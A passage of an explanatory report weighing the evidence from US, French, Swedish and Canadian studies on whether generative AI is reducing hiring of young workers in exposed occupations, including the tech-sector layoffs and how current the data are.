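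A large government survey, the American Community Survey, gives a reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in the survey, with a margin of error that included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They also cite an analysis of government administrative records by Tucker at the Census Bureau, which found a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

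The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. An employer survey or official count with the same detail on age and occupation would help, but the main US sources either don't collect that detail or have too few people in each group.

Other American research also shows that total employment has held up. Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI in 2025, before most of the layoffs that companies have since attributed to AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that the job market for entry-level workers worsened that year. The two findings are compatible, as the ADP records also show a weak market for beginners alongside stable total employment, but neither finding identifies AI as the cause. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the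 hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

### France, Sweden and Canada

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, France's central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms.

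This looks much like the American pattern, with one difference in design. The French hiring result compares occupations, but the result on total employment compares firms, and firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster. A firm that would have added 10% to its staff without AI but adds only 4% with it could look the same as a slower-growing firm that never adopted AI. This makes the lack of a visible difference in total employment weaker evidence that AI had no effect. Permanent staff are also harder to dismiss in France than in the United States, so French employers have more reason to adjust by hiring fewer people.

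Sweden has some of the best data, because its official registers cover the entire workforce. Researchers including Magnus Lodefalk, an economist at Örebro University, used them to track employment from 2019 to June 2025. Within the same employer, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The researchers attributed the overall drop in job adverts mainly to a weak economy, and only part of young people's difficulties to AI.

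The Swedish estimate is about a third of the American headline figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. The Swedish estimate ends a year earlier, compares people within firms and comes from a different labour market. The effect still appears in Sweden's full national register, which avoids the concern that the payroll customers in the American data may be unusual.

Canadian data give less support to the AI explanation. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a January report for Statistics Canada, reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States.

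In November, Statistics Canada again found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' report on the same study, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little AI exposure. This suggests a general cause, though AI may have had a smaller additional effect, which would appear as a larger fall in exposed jobs.

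The Bank of Canada has found that unemployed workers from occupations highly exposed to AI are increasingly struggling to find work. This could happen without a rise in layoffs if fewer employers wanted to hire them.

In June 2026, the French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI was still modest. AI can also create jobs by making workers more productive and raising demand for what they produce. If a study finds no change in total employment, these gains may have offset real losses.

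### What the studies say about technology firms

In these studies, AI's effect on jobs is hardest to isolate at technology companies, which made many of the layoffs that started this argument. They hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic, and their staff were among the first to use AI heavily. A tax change in 2022 also stopped US companies from deducting the full cost of research and software development in the year they paid for it, which made programmers more expensive to employ just before ChatGPT arrived.

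To address this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from their analysis, which hardly changed the gap for young workers. Removing technology firms made it only slightly smaller. This is good evidence that the national pattern is not just a result of Silicon Valley's overhiring, which is one of Hoffman's explanations for the shortage of entry-level jobs. But an analysis that excludes technology firms provides very little evidence about what happened inside them.

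There is less direct evidence on technology. INSEE, France's statistics office, reported in March 2026 that IT employment was declining in both countries (*With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more*). Either AI or the end of the boom would produce that decline. In Canada, hiring for coding-heavy jobs has dropped sharply since late 2022, but Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon* describes this as a correction after the pandemic surge.

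These data cannot identify the cause of LinkedIn's layoffs. Occupational studies find that AI has probably affected mainly the hiring of people under 26, whereas LinkedIn dismissed existing staff, including managers, and nobody has published the ages of those dismissed. On this evidence, the first place to look for an effect of AI on LinkedIn's workforce would be a drop in its hiring of junior engineers.

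LinkedIn's own analysis in 2026 concluded that AI was not yet causing the decline in hiring. This can be reconciled with the Stanford study. The ADP records show hiring rates falling since 2022 at every age and every level of AI exposure, so something other than AI probably caused most of the general decline. AI could still be the reason young workers in exposed jobs are doing worse than everyone else.

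LinkedIn is well placed to study hiring because employers advertise on its site and members record their job changes there. But members choose what to put on their profiles, and may wait months to report losing a job. LinkedIn also sells AI recruiting tools, which gives it a reason to prefer a finding that AI isn't reducing hiring. Its conclusion is plausible mainly because independent records support it.

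### How old the data are

AI is improving quickly enough for the age of the data to matter.

| Study | Data end | Age in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US payrolls | June 2026 | 5 months |
| Mehdi and Frenette, Canada | December 2025 | 11 months |
| Lambert and Schindler, four countries | 2025 | about a year or more |
| Lodefalk and others, Sweden | June 2025 | 17 months |
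| American Community Survey comparison | 2024 | about 2 years |

The newest of these data end before the autumn's AI models came out and before November, when employers attributed nearly 21,000 job cuts to AI. At the pace METR measured, the length of task AI can complete would have grown about two and a half times between the end of June and late November. Companies take time to adopt new tools, so employment may respond to those models much later.

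The exposure scores are also becoming outdated. The Stanford study's main score rates what GPT-4, a model from 2023, made possible. Some occupations it ranks as safe may no longer be safe, and job losses among young workers in those occupations would make the measured gap smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with five other scores and plan to update their main figures every month.

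LinkedIn's layoffs in California took effect on 13 July, thirteen days after the ADP payroll data end, so those job losses would not yet appear in the data even if the sample included LinkedIn's staff.
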